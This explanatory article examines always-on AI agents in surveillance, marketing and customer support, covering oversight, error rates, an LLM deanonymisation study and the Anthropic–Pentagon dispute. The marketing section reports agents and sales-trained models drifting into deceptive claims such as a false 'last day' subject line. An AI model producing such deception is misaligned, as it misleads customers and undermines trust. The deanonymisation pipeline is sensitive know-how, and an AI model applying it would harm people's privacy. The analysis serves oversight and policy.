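# AI agents running continuously in surveillance, marketing and customer support: risks and oversight

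## How an AI agent works around the clock, and what that changes

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, that runs in a loop and uses tools to take actions as well as write text. The tools are ordinary software functions that, for example, look up a customer's account or send an email. A continuous agent starts on a schedule or in response to an incoming event and keeps working with no person present. Organisations use continuous agents to watch camera and social media feeds, run marketing campaigns, and answer customers and act on their requests.

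The model only turns text (and often images) into text, so it cannot send an email by itself. A surrounding program, the runtime, passes text to the model, reads the output and runs any tool named in it. Roumeliotis and Sapkota (2026), in *OpenClaw and Ollama in Agentic AI*, separate these layers and argue that persistence and tool use come from the assembled system rather than from the model alone. The system also includes a memory, which holds notes and records that outlast a single run, and a trigger, which is either a schedule or an event such as a new message.

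AI agents vary in how much they decide for themselves. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes five levels of autonomy. At the fourth, people decide which functions exist, and the system chooses which to run, when and how. At the fifth, the model writes and runs new code, and the paper argues that nobody should build such systems. The three deployments in the table are invented, as are their numbers, and all three are at the fourth level.

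| Invented deployment | What starts a run | What the agent reads | What it can do without asking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A city's network of 600 street cameras | Motion or crowd detection on any camera; a new public post naming a place in the city | Video clips, social media posts, descriptions of wanted people | Send an alert to the police control room |
| A clothing retailer's outreach campaign | A timetable, every morning at six | 200,000 customer records, replies, sales and advertising results | Choose recipients, write and send messages, move money between advertisements |
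| A telecom company's support desk | Each incoming email or chat message | The message, the customer's account, notes from earlier contacts | Change a tariff, pay a refund of up to €50, reply |

### One email, step by step

Suppose that at 02:40 a telecom customer writes that the company has charged her twice for March and that she wants the money back.

1. The mail server registers the message, and that event starts a run. The support office is empty.
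2. The runtime assembles a text for the model. It contains the company's standing instructions, the email, a description of each tool and any notes from the customer's earlier contacts.
3. The model's output is a request to look up her account. The runtime performs the lookup and adds the result to the text: two charges of €38, both dated 3 March.
4. The runtime sends the longer text back to the model. This time the output is a request to refund €38. The amount is under the limit, so the payment goes through.
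5. Another pass produces an apology, which the email tool sends.
6. On the last pass the agent stores a note, "duplicate charge, refunded", and the output marks the task as complete. The runtime then waits for the next message.

In fact, the customer has two phone lines on her account, and both charges were correct. Every tool did what its programmers intended, and no error message appeared. This is a silent failure, a fault whose signal never reaches a person who could act on it. The note makes matters worse, because when April's bill shows two charges again and she writes back, the agent starts from a record that treats the billing error as established.

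### What continuous running changes

Someone who uses a chatbot reads the answer and usually decides what to do with it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agent products from public information. It reports that Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, in their ordinary chat form, carry out one set of actions and then wait for the user. On business platforms, by contrast, people design the agent on a visual canvas and set its triggers and limits. An event such as a new email or a database change can then start the agent. For six of the 30 products, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google Gemini Enterprise, the index records that agents can run this way with no human involvement during the task.

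The input is different too. A chatbot's prompts generally come from a user who wants a good answer. The support agent reads whatever anyone sends to a public address, and the city's agent reads posts by people who may have strong reasons to mislead it, including by prompt injection (planting text for the agent to treat as an instruction).

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines an always-on agent by what it retains, not by how long it runs. An agent that runs once a day qualifies if stored state affects what it does, while one that runs nonstop but erases its state between requests does not. This test is narrower than the absence of a person, but it identifies a real hazard. A summary from months ago can override fresh evidence because the memory search ranks it higher, and a stored credential can keep giving access to a system long after someone meant it to expire.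 Checking the current input fixes neither problem. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, only 27 offered any way to undo stored state, known as rollback.

Speed is the simplest difference. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day takes about seven a minute, day and night. At 30 seconds per action, reviewing one day's work would take a person 83 hours, so a company would need ten or eleven people reviewing full time.

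That volume also changes what a small error rate means. Say the support agent gets 0.5% of its actions wrong, a rate that many managers would accept from a new employee:

10,000 actions × 0.005 = 50 errors a day

That comes to about 18,000 a year. The error rate per customer is higher than the rate per action, because one case takes several actions. If a case takes five actions and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.995⁵, or about 2.5%. This assumes that the agent does not notice and correct its own mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) still listed recovery from basic errors in longer workflows as something leading systems struggled with.

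The assumption that errors are independent is weak. If they were, the daily count would stay between roughly 36 and 64 on 19 days out of 20, and a manager could plan for it. But every run uses the same model, instructions and tools. If the billing system starts to display two-line accounts in a new format, the agent may misread all of them from then on. Nine days without errors followed by 500 errors on the tenth would still average 50 a day, but the tenth day would be much worse. Human staff also share bad manuals, but twenty clerks will not all misread a bill in the same way, and one of them may ask a colleague. Errors can also have a common cause across companies. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all the products in their index depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, so an outage or a loss of safety in one family could affect many deployers at once.

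### Where people supervise, and who they are

A deployer can have a person oversee an agent's actions at three points. With *approval before action*, often called human in the loop, a person must approve a step before the agent carries it out. At the telecom company, a supervisor must approve any refund above €50. With *live monitoring*, or human on the loop, a person watches the agent work and can intervene, as an operator in the city's control room might. With *review after the fact*, a person checks all completed actions or a sample of them. The retailer's marketing manager, for example, might read fifty of yesterday's messages.

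Requiring a person's approval can stop a mistake before it does harm, but it also holds up the work. At 02:40, either the customer waits until morning or someone works a night shift. Live monitoring requires an agent slow enough for a person to follow and a way to halt it. Review after the fact takes little effort and keeps the agent fast, which suits actions the company can reverse, such as a refund, but not those it can't, such as sending a message. None of the three guarantees that the person will notice an error, since people tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

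Products vary in how well they support these arrangements. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, requires approvals by default, but its automatically triggered agents can run in the background without them. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues indexed, five offer a "watch mode" for critical actions. Twenty document a way to pause or stop the agent, while four others that act autonomously document none. On some business platforms, the only choice is to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. These findings come from public documentation as of the end of 2025, not product tests, so some products may have undocumented controls.

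The best data on how people use agents comes from a developer, Anthropic. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers nearly a million tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's programming interface. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. I would not assume that these figures apply to customer support or marketing.

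Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls, and nearly half were for software engineering. Anthropic gives emailing a customer as an example of an irreversible action, and the retailer's agent sends such emails all day.

Human involvement was also less common on harder tasks, appearing in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed, which is plausible for programmers at their screens. But an agent running overnight has nobody to interrupt it unless the deployer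 has assigned someone to watch it.

All such arrangements involve four roles. The developer builds the model or the product, though often a different company builds each. The deployer, here the city, the retailer or the telecom company, puts the agent to use. A reviewer approves, watches or checks its actions. The affected person bears the result and may have no dealings with the other three, as when a camera records a passer-by who never agreed to it. Knowledge is split between these parties. Staufer and colleagues point out that the platform company cannot foresee every use of its product, and the business that uses it cannot inspect the underlying model.

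### What organisations gain, and how many use agents

Running AI agents around the clock has benefits. A customer who loses her connection at 02:40 can get help at 02:41. Agents can also monitor 600 cameras or write separately to 200,000 people, which no control room or marketing team could do on its own. Mitchell and colleagues note that software does not get tired or hungry, which may make it more consistent, but they add that language models can treat similar cases differently.

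The evidence on financial returns is more mixed. According to a post on the Siemens community site, productivity studies in Stanford University's AI Index show gains of 14% to 26% in customer support and software development, but weaker or negative effects in work that needs more judgement. In *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, eight in ten respondents say that AI has made them personally more productive. Yet only 37% see any contribution to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier, according to ICT Business' *AI Adoption Outruns Financial Returns*. Respondents most often report lower costs in areas such as service operations, and higher revenue in areas such as marketing and sales.

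Official statistics show much less AI use than headlines suggest. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), based on 9,251 responses, found that 19.2% of businesses had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the past year, three times the share in 2024. Of those businesses, 28.2% used virtual agents or chatbots, 19.8% marketing automation, 13.7% AI decision systems and 4.6% computer vision. About 5% of all Canadian businesses therefore use virtual agents or chatbots. This category does not distinguish chatbots that only answer questions from agents that pay refunds.

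In the United States, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, most commonly sales and marketing. Weighted by employment, the share rises to 32%, because large firms are more likely to use AI. Two thirds of users employed it only to assist with tasks. About 117,000 businesses answered the survey, but the response rate was around 10%.

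Based on *AI is gaining ground in French firms* (Genre and Parpais, 2026), at most about 17% of French firms with 20 or more employees use AI agents. The paper reports that 67% of these firms use generative AI, but only a quarter of those users chose the category that contains AI agents, which also contains coding tools. The survey leaves out the smallest firms and counts experiments as use.

Figures on the use of agents come mostly from consultancies, whose respondents are not a random sample of businesses. In McKinsey's 2025 data, reproduced in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), use at scale was below 10% in nearly every business function, although it reached 21% in service operations in the technology sector. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that a year later, with 1,719 responses, IT led at 12% and knowledge management followed at 11%, so marketing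 and customer service were at 11% or lower. Communicate's *Most CMOs see AI transforming marketing, but few adopt Agentic AI* reports that 8% of the 300 marketing chiefs Boston Consulting Group surveyed were running campaigns in which several agents operate autonomously.

Vendors publish higher figures. *Google Cloud study says 52% of firms use AI agents* (eCommerceNews, 2026) describes a Google Cloud survey of 3,466 senior executives, which found agents in use at 52% of large organisations. Part of the gap comes from who is surveyed and what counts as use. A large company with one agent in one department counts as a user in such a survey, but may be far from using agents at scale. The Canadian, American and French surveys all sample businesses, so they don't cover a city that uses an agent to monitor its cameras.

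## Surveillance agents and the people they flag

Surveillance using camera and social media feeds usually has five steps. A system collects images and posts, matches them with records from other sources, scores the results, and sends an alert when a score is high enough. Then someone, often a police officer, acts against the person flagged. The middle steps used to take many hours of staff time, which limited how many people a police force could watch. AI agents remove much of that work. Because they examine so much more material, even accurate agents can flag far more innocent people than guilty ones.

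### From collection to action

In the United States, data collection often starts with an automated licence plate reader sold by Flock Safety. The camera photographs passing vehicles, reads their plates and compares them with lists of stolen or wanted cars. The system also stores the time and place of each sighting so that police can search them later. Another company, Axon, sells Fusus, software that police use to watch a city from a real-time crime centre. According to NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026), such software also takes in data from body cameras, dashcams, emergency calls, gunshot detectors and the cameras of businesses that opt in. Just over 100 agencies had Fusus in 2024, and Axon says the number has more than doubled since.

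In the uses that police described to NPR, officers do the searching. An agent running continuously could do this instead, following someone along a street from one camera to the next or reading every new post that names a place.

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has planned monitoring of this kind using both people and software. In October 2025 Wired reported on documents showing that ICE planned for nearly 30 contractors to turn social media posts into leads for arrests. They would work at two centres, in Vermont and California, and the California centre would run around the clock. Contractors would have to return the most urgent cases within 30 minutes, and ICE asked bidders how they would use AI. The same month The Lever reported that ICE had bought a $5.7 million licence for software from Zignal Labs, which advertises that it analyses more than 8 billion posts a day.

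Matching links these records to a person. A police captain in Oklahoma City told NPR that without shared software his analysts might have to work in 40 different systems. Older matching tools need an identifier that both databases share, such as a phone number. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* gives the example of FALCON-SA, a tool from the data company Palantir that ICE uses to link government and commercial records. Language models can also compare what people wrote and how they wrote it, so they can link records that share no name or number.

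Older video detectors needed training on each thing they had to find, such as a gun or an abandoned bag. A language model that accepts images can work from a written description. This is useful for finding a lost child in a yellow coat, but it also means that a police force can change whom the system looks for by editing one sentence, without buying anything or asking the city council.

The alert itself can mislead. A plate reader sends a plate number and a photograph, which an officer can compare in seconds. An agent can send a readable summary of a person's movements, posts and associates, in which everything after an early, doubtful match depends on that match. An officer who reads "the suspect then drove to" may not realise that the agent only guessed who was driving, and a 30-minute deadline leaves little time to check.

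### The evidence that these tools help

Police cite specific successes. A lieutenant in Greenville County, South Carolina, told NPR that Fusus helped his department find a man who had shot an officer and fled, by combining city camera footage with licence plate data. Other officers say crime centres have found missing children and shown officers a dangerous scene before they entered it. These accounts come from the departments themselves, and we can't tell from them how often police would have succeeded without the technology.

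Controlled comparisons also show a benefit, though a smaller one than the anecdotes suggest. Rachael Arietti's *Do real-time crime centers improve case clearance?* (2024) studied Chicago, where police districts opened their centres at different times. The share of cases police solved rose by about 5% for violent crime and 12% for property crime. A 2019 review of 40 years of research on cameras in general, by Eric Piza and colleagues, found about 13% less crime in areas with cameras than in comparison areas. The effect was larger where staff actively watched the screens.

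The benefit is probably real, but humans ran the centres in these studies, and neither study counted the innocent people police stopped. The Chicago result also concerns crimes that had already happened. Someone investigating a known shooting has a time, a place and often a description. An agent watching every camera for unreported crimes has none of these, so its alerts are much less likely to be right.

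### A thousand cameras and five real events

In a hypothetical network of 1,000 cameras, each camera sends the agent one clip a minute. Across the network, five clips a day show a real event, such as a person with a gun. The agent detects 90% of real events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless clips, rates that a vendor could advertise as excellent.

- Clips a day: 1,000 × 60 × 24 = 1,440,000
- True alerts: 5 × 0.9 = 4.5
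- False alerts: 1,439,995 × 0.001 ≈ 1,440
- Precision: 4.5 ÷ 1,444.5 ≈ 0.3%

Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is about one in 320 here, and a false alert arrives every minute, day and night. Precision is this low because real events are rare among everything the agent examines (a low base rate). For half its alerts to be correct, the agent would have to wrongly flag only about three harmless clips in a million.

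False alerts can cluster, like the support agent's errors. If the agent mistakes a shop mannequin for an armed man, a single camera pointed at it could produce all 1,440 false alerts. Somebody will notice and fix that, but errors spread over a thousand cameras are harder to spot.

Social media has the same problem on a larger scale. Zignal advertises a volume of 8 billion posts a day. At that volume, even a false positive rate of one in a million would produce 8,000 false flags daily.

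The usual remedy is a second check. The table continues the invented example, assuming in every row that the check passes 90% of the true alerts.

| Second check | True alerts left | False alerts left | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.5 | 1,440 | 0.3% |
| Independent; wrongly passes 1% of false alerts | 4.05 | 14 | 22% |
| The same, but 30% of false alerts fool both checks | 4.05 | 442 | 0.9% |
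| A reviewer who agrees with 90% of all alerts | 4.05 | 1,296 | 0.3% |

An independent second check raises precision about seventyfold, but nearly four in five of the remaining alerts are still false. An officer should therefore treat an alert as a reason to look further, not as grounds for an arrest. The check also discards one true alert in ten.

Most of the gain disappears if both checks make the same mistakes. A second language model given the same dark, blurred clip will often report the same nonexistent gun, especially since most agent products rely on the same three model families. A person who sees the clip labelled "firearm, 94%" isn't independent either, because automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's suggestions, pushes the reviewer towards the last row of the table. Analysts may also expect more blame for ignoring a flag that proves right than for acting on one that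 proves wrong, according to Just Security.

An independent check therefore has to use different evidence rather than another look at the same clip. A second camera angle, an officer's own view of the scene or a phone call to the shop could each contradict what the clip appears to show.

### Stops and arrests that followed a false match

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Face recognition software had matched a still from the shop's security video with an old driving licence photograph of him. Detectives then showed six photographs to a security contractor, who picked out Williams. The contractor had not seen the theft and knew the thief only from the same video, so this choice did not independently confirm the match. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors later dropped the case. Under a 2024 settlement,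 Detroit police may no longer make an arrest or hold such a photo identification based solely on a face recognition lead.

In that case an officer had requested the search, but at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, software was monitoring the cameras continuously. In October 2025 the software, Omnilert's gun detection system, mistook a 16-year-old's crisp packet for a firearm. The school district's security staff reviewed the alert and correctly cancelled it, but the principal did not realise this and contacted the school's police officer, who called for support. Police arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed the student. An alert could reach armed officers quickly, but there was no equally reliable way to tell them that it had been cancelled.

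Officers could catch some false alerts with a quick check. In Española, New Mexico, in 2023, a Flock camera misread a 2 on a licence plate as a 7, and the resulting number matched a stolen car. Officers stopped two sisters at gunpoint, one of them 12 years old, and handcuffed them. Comparing the car's plate with the one in the alert would have exposed the mistake.

Private security has produced similar errors on a larger scale. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of US stores to alert staff to people it suspected of theft. In a December 2023 complaint, the Federal Trade Commission described thousands of false matches. One photograph set off more than 900 alerts in five days at over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. No shopper could have visited all of those stores in that time. Employees followed customers, searched them or called the police, and in one case stopped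 and searched an 11-year-old girl. The commission found that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before deploying it, and barred the company from using face recognition for surveillance for five years.

These systems were single-purpose tools, not AI agents as described above, and people still failed to catch their mistakes. When an agent gathers the supporting records itself, the person reviewing the case has more to read but less independent evidence.

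### Putting a name to an anonymous account

Monitoring social media is also difficult because many accounts carry no real name. Until recently, this gave ordinary users some protection, because an investigator might need hours to identify one of them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how much of that protection remains.

The researchers first tested an agent with web search on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model stripped out names, web links and account handles, and the agent then had to identify each person from a summary of their posts. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

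The larger tests used a fixed four-step procedure. First, a language model extracts identifying details, such as a job, city or hobby, from a person's posts. A search then looks through thousands of profiles for those with the most similar details. Another model reasons over that shortlist and picks the most likely match. Finally, the system assigns the match a confidence level and gives no answer if that level is too low.

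The paper's headline result is up to 68% recall at 90% precision. Recall is the share of people with a true match whom the system correctly identifies, so it found about two thirds of them, and nine in ten of its answers were right. The best older method found almost none. The word "up to" matters, because results varied widely between datasets:

- **Hacker News and LinkedIn.** For 987 LinkedIn profiles, the system found 68% of the matching accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000, both at 90% precision.
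- **Reddit film forums.** The researchers split the posts of 9,781 users between a general film forum and five smaller ones. Using only opinions about films, the system rejoined 8.5% of the halves at 90% precision. For users who had mentioned ten or more of the same films in both, it rejoined 48%.
- **Reddit over time.** They split users' comments into an earlier and a later part, at least a year apart, and hid the matches among 10,000 candidates. The system still identified about a third of users at 99% precision.

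Real anonymous accounts are probably harder to identify. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their recall figures may be too high because people who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over better to anonymous accounts, since a careful system can decline to answer.

The low base rate of matches in police use casts doubt on that argument. In the main tests, every account had a true match among the candidates, but if a police agent compared forum users with a watchlist, hardly any would have a match. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their method would still find 9% of matchable users at 90% precision if only one account in 10,000 had a match. To reach that precision, the system could wrongly name someone for only about one in a million accounts without a match. They tested 5,000 such accounts, too few to measure an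 error rate that low. If the true error rate were one in 5,000, precision would be about 4%.

I think the cost matters more than any one recall figure. At a few dollars a person, an agency no longer needs a strong reason to try, and can try on everyone who posted about a protest.

### Harm from records that are correct

In a hypothetical case, an agent correctly matches four records to one woman: her car is near a hospital every Tuesday morning, her phone is off for three hours, she has bought headscarves, and someone writing in her style has asked about nausea from an anonymous account. Each record is harmless by itself, and many strangers could have seen any one of them. Together they show that she probably has cancer, which she has told nobody at work.

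The harm from what a profile discloses differs from misidentification because it gets worse as accuracy improves. Police can release someone they wrongly stopped and apologise, but nobody can make an employer or official forget what a correct profile disclosed. The person profiled may also never learn that the profile exists, in which case she cannot appeal.

Joined records also let an official search for people with a particular trait, even when no crime has been committed. Just Security suggests that an analyst could ask a language model who in a dataset is likely to attend a protest against ICE or organise a rally against abortion. Some of the answers will be wrong, because such models infer political views from text that never states them.

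Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told NPR that the effort of following someone used to limit surveillance. A deputy police director in Maryland answered that police are looking only at people who commit crimes. That is how her department intends to use the system, but the system still has to record everyone to find those people, and a later government could use those records differently.

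### Anthropic, the Pentagon and data for sale

In 2026, the US Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War) and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, publicly disputed who may combine such records and on whose authority.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a person's location history. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, it extended that reasoning to shorter periods. According to Just Security, government agencies maintain that these rulings cover only data they compel a company to produce, so they buy similar data from commercial brokers without a warrant. In 2020, journalists found that US Special Operations Command had bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. In 2024, the House of Representatives passed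 a bill to stop federal agencies from buying data that would otherwise require a warrant, but the Senate never took it up.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began. Anthropic's terms for the military had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

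Purchased data became a main point of dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Çıt, in *Anthropic resumes $200 million US Defense Department contract talks*, traces the breakdown to Anthropic's refusal to delete a clause that ruled out "analysis of bulk acquired data". The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic Pentagon breakdown* summarises press reports that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, wanted permission to process commercial data such as locations and browsing histories. According to The New York Times, Anthropic was willing to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under the foreign intelligence surveillance law, and wanted a binding promise only about the commercial data.

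Anthropic argues that legality is a poor test when the law predates the technology. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a statement quoted in Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* that AI can turn "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a full picture of anyone's life. The company also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology supported Anthropic in court, describing how much data the military and other agencies already collect and the dangers of applying AI to it (ACLU and CDT, 2026).

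The Pentagon replied that elected governments, not suppliers, decide how the military operates. Its officials said existing law and policy already forbid mass surveillance of Americans, so the clause was unnecessary. Michael also told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected the military to call them in real time for an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

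Both sides have a point, and they disagree largely about what "surveillance" means. If buying and analysing location records doesn't count, the Pentagon can promise not to conduct mass surveillance and still do what Anthropic feared. But it's hard to defend leaving that definition to a company. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, told Axios that neither the Pentagon nor a company should write these rules. A private contract is also a weak safeguard. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that Anthropic could neither see how the military used Claude nor enforce its terms by technical means.

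On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply chain risk. That label excludes a supplier from certain defence work. Anthropic sued in two courts, which ruled differently.

On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, applying a different statute, voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to block national security work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the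 Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks a rehearing is likely.

Neither ruling closes the gap in the law on purchased data. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, for "lawful operational use" of their AI on classified networks. OpenAI says its agreement bans mass domestic surveillance, but Axios reported that the agreement does not explicitly rule out analyzing purchased data.

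### What the EU and American states forbid

The European Union has gone further in banning particular uses. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has prohibited police from identifying people in public places in real time by their faces or other biometric traits. Police may still do this to find missing people or specific victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must allow the use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it in advance. In an emergency, police may start first but must request approval within 24 hours.

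The same article bans several practices that a surveillance agent could otherwise carry out:

- building face databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or camera footage
- inferring emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to deduce traits such as race, religion or political opinions
- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits

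These bans don't cover licence plates, and they probably don't cover an agent that identifies an anonymous author from the facts in their posts. Separate, looser rules apply to searching recorded footage for a face. The ban on real-time identification applies only to law enforcement, so a shop's system falls mainly under data protection law. The Act also exempts military and national security uses, so it would not settle a dispute like Anthropic's.

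The United States has no comparable federal law, and state and city rules differ widely. San Francisco barred its own departments from using face recognition in 2019. Portland, Oregon, extended its ban to private businesses in places open to the public. Illinois requires companies to get consent before they collect face scans or fingerprints, and lets people sue those that don't. Maryland restricts police face recognition to listed serious crimes and does not accept a match as the only basis for an arrest. Virginia limits storage of licence plate data to 21 days in most cases, while New Hampshire requires deletion within three minutes unless a plate matches a wanted list. A deployer that works across state lines can't assume that a search allowed in one place is allowed in another.

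### Safeguards for surveillance agents

Corroboration matters most because so many alerts are wrong. Before anyone acts against a person, the deployer should require evidence from a different source than the alert. For a licence plate, an officer can read the plate, check the car's make and colour against the theft report, and confirm that the report is still current. For a face match, the deployer needs evidence that places the person at the scene, and for an anonymous post, proof of who controls the account. If an alert is urgent, officers can go and look without treating the person in the image as a suspect. Any cancellation must reach everyone who received the alert.

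Each search also needs a reason and a case number, entered before it runs. When an agent runs the search, a person has to supply the reason, because a language model can produce a plausible justification for any search. A log of such justifications would look better than a log of honest ones but reveal less.

Search logs have already exposed questionable uses. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that a Texas officer had searched more than 83,000 Flock cameras across the country for a woman and had logged an abortion as the reason. The sheriff said that her family feared for her safety. The public learned of the search only because the officer recorded a specific reason and outsiders obtained the log. If the entry had been just "investigation", as is common, they could not have seen why the officer was looking for her. An auditor independent of the police force should therefore have access to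 the logs, and officers should not be able to edit them.

Short retention periods limit the harm from joined records, since an agent cannot add last year's journeys to a profile if the city has deleted them. However, police may learn of a crime after the footage is gone. A reasonable compromise is to delete unmatched records within days and keep those tied to an open case. The same limits must apply to the agent's notes and summaries, which otherwise preserve the deleted information.

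Limits on using an agent for new purposes have to cover its instructions as well as its data. If a city approved a system to find stolen cars, a new instruction to look for people at a demonstration should need the same approval as a new system. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor, suggested to NPR that lawmakers also restrict surveillance near sensitive places such as abortion clinics and immigration courts. A deployer can enforce that restriction in software by blocking the agent's access to cameras near those places.

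Spot audits test whether people follow these rules. If 1% of searches are improper, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one improper search. The auditor should compare each sampled search with its case file, since the stated reason alone proves little. In the invented network, the agent misses one real event every two days among nearly three million clips, so a random sample would almost never include it. To measure how often the agent misses events, the deployer has to stage some in front of the cameras and count how many it reports.

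## Marketing agents and what they send, target and spend

A marketing agent deals with the public directly, whereas a surveillance agent usually reports to a person who decides whether to act. Suppose the fictional retailer's agent, which starts work at six every morning, has to sell winter coats this week.

| Step | What the agent does | What a person used to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the audience | Picks 48,000 customers who seem likely to buy a coat | Whether any of them had opted out, and why they were on the list |
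| Write variants | Drafts 20 versions of the message | That the coat is waterproof and the sale does end on Sunday |
| Send or call | Passes the messages to a mailing or calling service | The hour, the volume, and consent for that channel |
| Read replies | Sorts them into orders, questions and refusals | That "please stop", however worded, reached the opt-out list |
| Move budget | Shifts money to the advertisements with the most sales | That the clicks came from people and the cost per sale made sense |
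| Repeat | Drops weak variants and writes more like the winners | That the winning message was still true |

Few companies wrote these checks down. They happened because the work was slow. A copywriter had to ask someone whether a coat was waterproof, for example, and whoever loaded the mailing list noticed if it had doubled in size. A company that gives these steps to an agent loses the checks unless it deliberately rebuilds them. Within days, the agent may be sending a message based on recent results without anyone having reviewed either.

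### How much of a campaign the platforms run

The large advertising platforms already sell standard products that automate much of ad creation, targeting and spending. Campaign Asia's *Meta aims to fully automate ad creation with AI by 2026* describes a plan, first reported by The Wall Street Journal, under which an advertiser would supply a product image and a budget and Meta's software would create and target the ads. EMARKETER's *Meta expands AI business assistant to all advertisers* reports that advertisers can already use Meta's Advantage+ suite as a fully automated system for winning sales and leads. Google's Performance Max likewise sets bids, picks placements and combines text and images across Google's own sites.

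Advertisers can also use their own agents. Meta (2026) announced in July that developers could set the rules for such agents across many ad accounts at once. Before that, someone had to set them one account or catalogue at a time, which was impractical for an agency with hundreds of clients.

By late 2026 an advertiser could leave a whole campaign to software, though the Boston Consulting Group survey suggests that few had done so. A platform also has a conflict of interest because it earns more when its customers spend more, so its software is unreliable for judging whether a budget is too high.

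### Why optimising for sales produces false claims

In an invented example, the retailer's agent writes 20 subject lines. Nineteen are true, and each gets clicks from 3% of recipients. The twentieth is "Last day of the sale", although the sale runs for another week, and it gets clicks from 4%. The agent compares the results and sends the false line to everyone the next morning. It chose that line for its click rate, and nobody had asked it to deceive anyone. False claims often work well because they don't have to fit the facts.

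The pressure can increase if a company also trains the model on its sales results. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote competing sales pitches for 1,024 electronics products from Amazon, and 20 customers simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. The researchers then trained one version of each model on the winning pitches, and a second version on both the winning pitches and predicting the customers' comments. The trained models competed against the originals on 1,024 new products, and GPT-4o compared each pitch with the product description.

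The paper's summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. "Sales" here means choices by simulated customers, so the trained model won about 56% of contests instead of 50%. The two figures also come from different versions of the training, both applied to Llama:

| Llama's training | Gain in contests won | Pitches that misrepresented the product |
| --- | --- | --- |
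| None | – | 2.28% |
| Winning pitches | 6.3 points | 2.41% (up 5.7%) |
| Winning pitches and customers' comments | 5.9 points | 2.60% (up 14.0%) |

The 14% rise amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024, and it depends entirely on one of the three runs of the researchers' checker. In that run, the number of flagged pitches rose from 18 before training to 28 after. In each of the other two runs, it was 26 both before and after.

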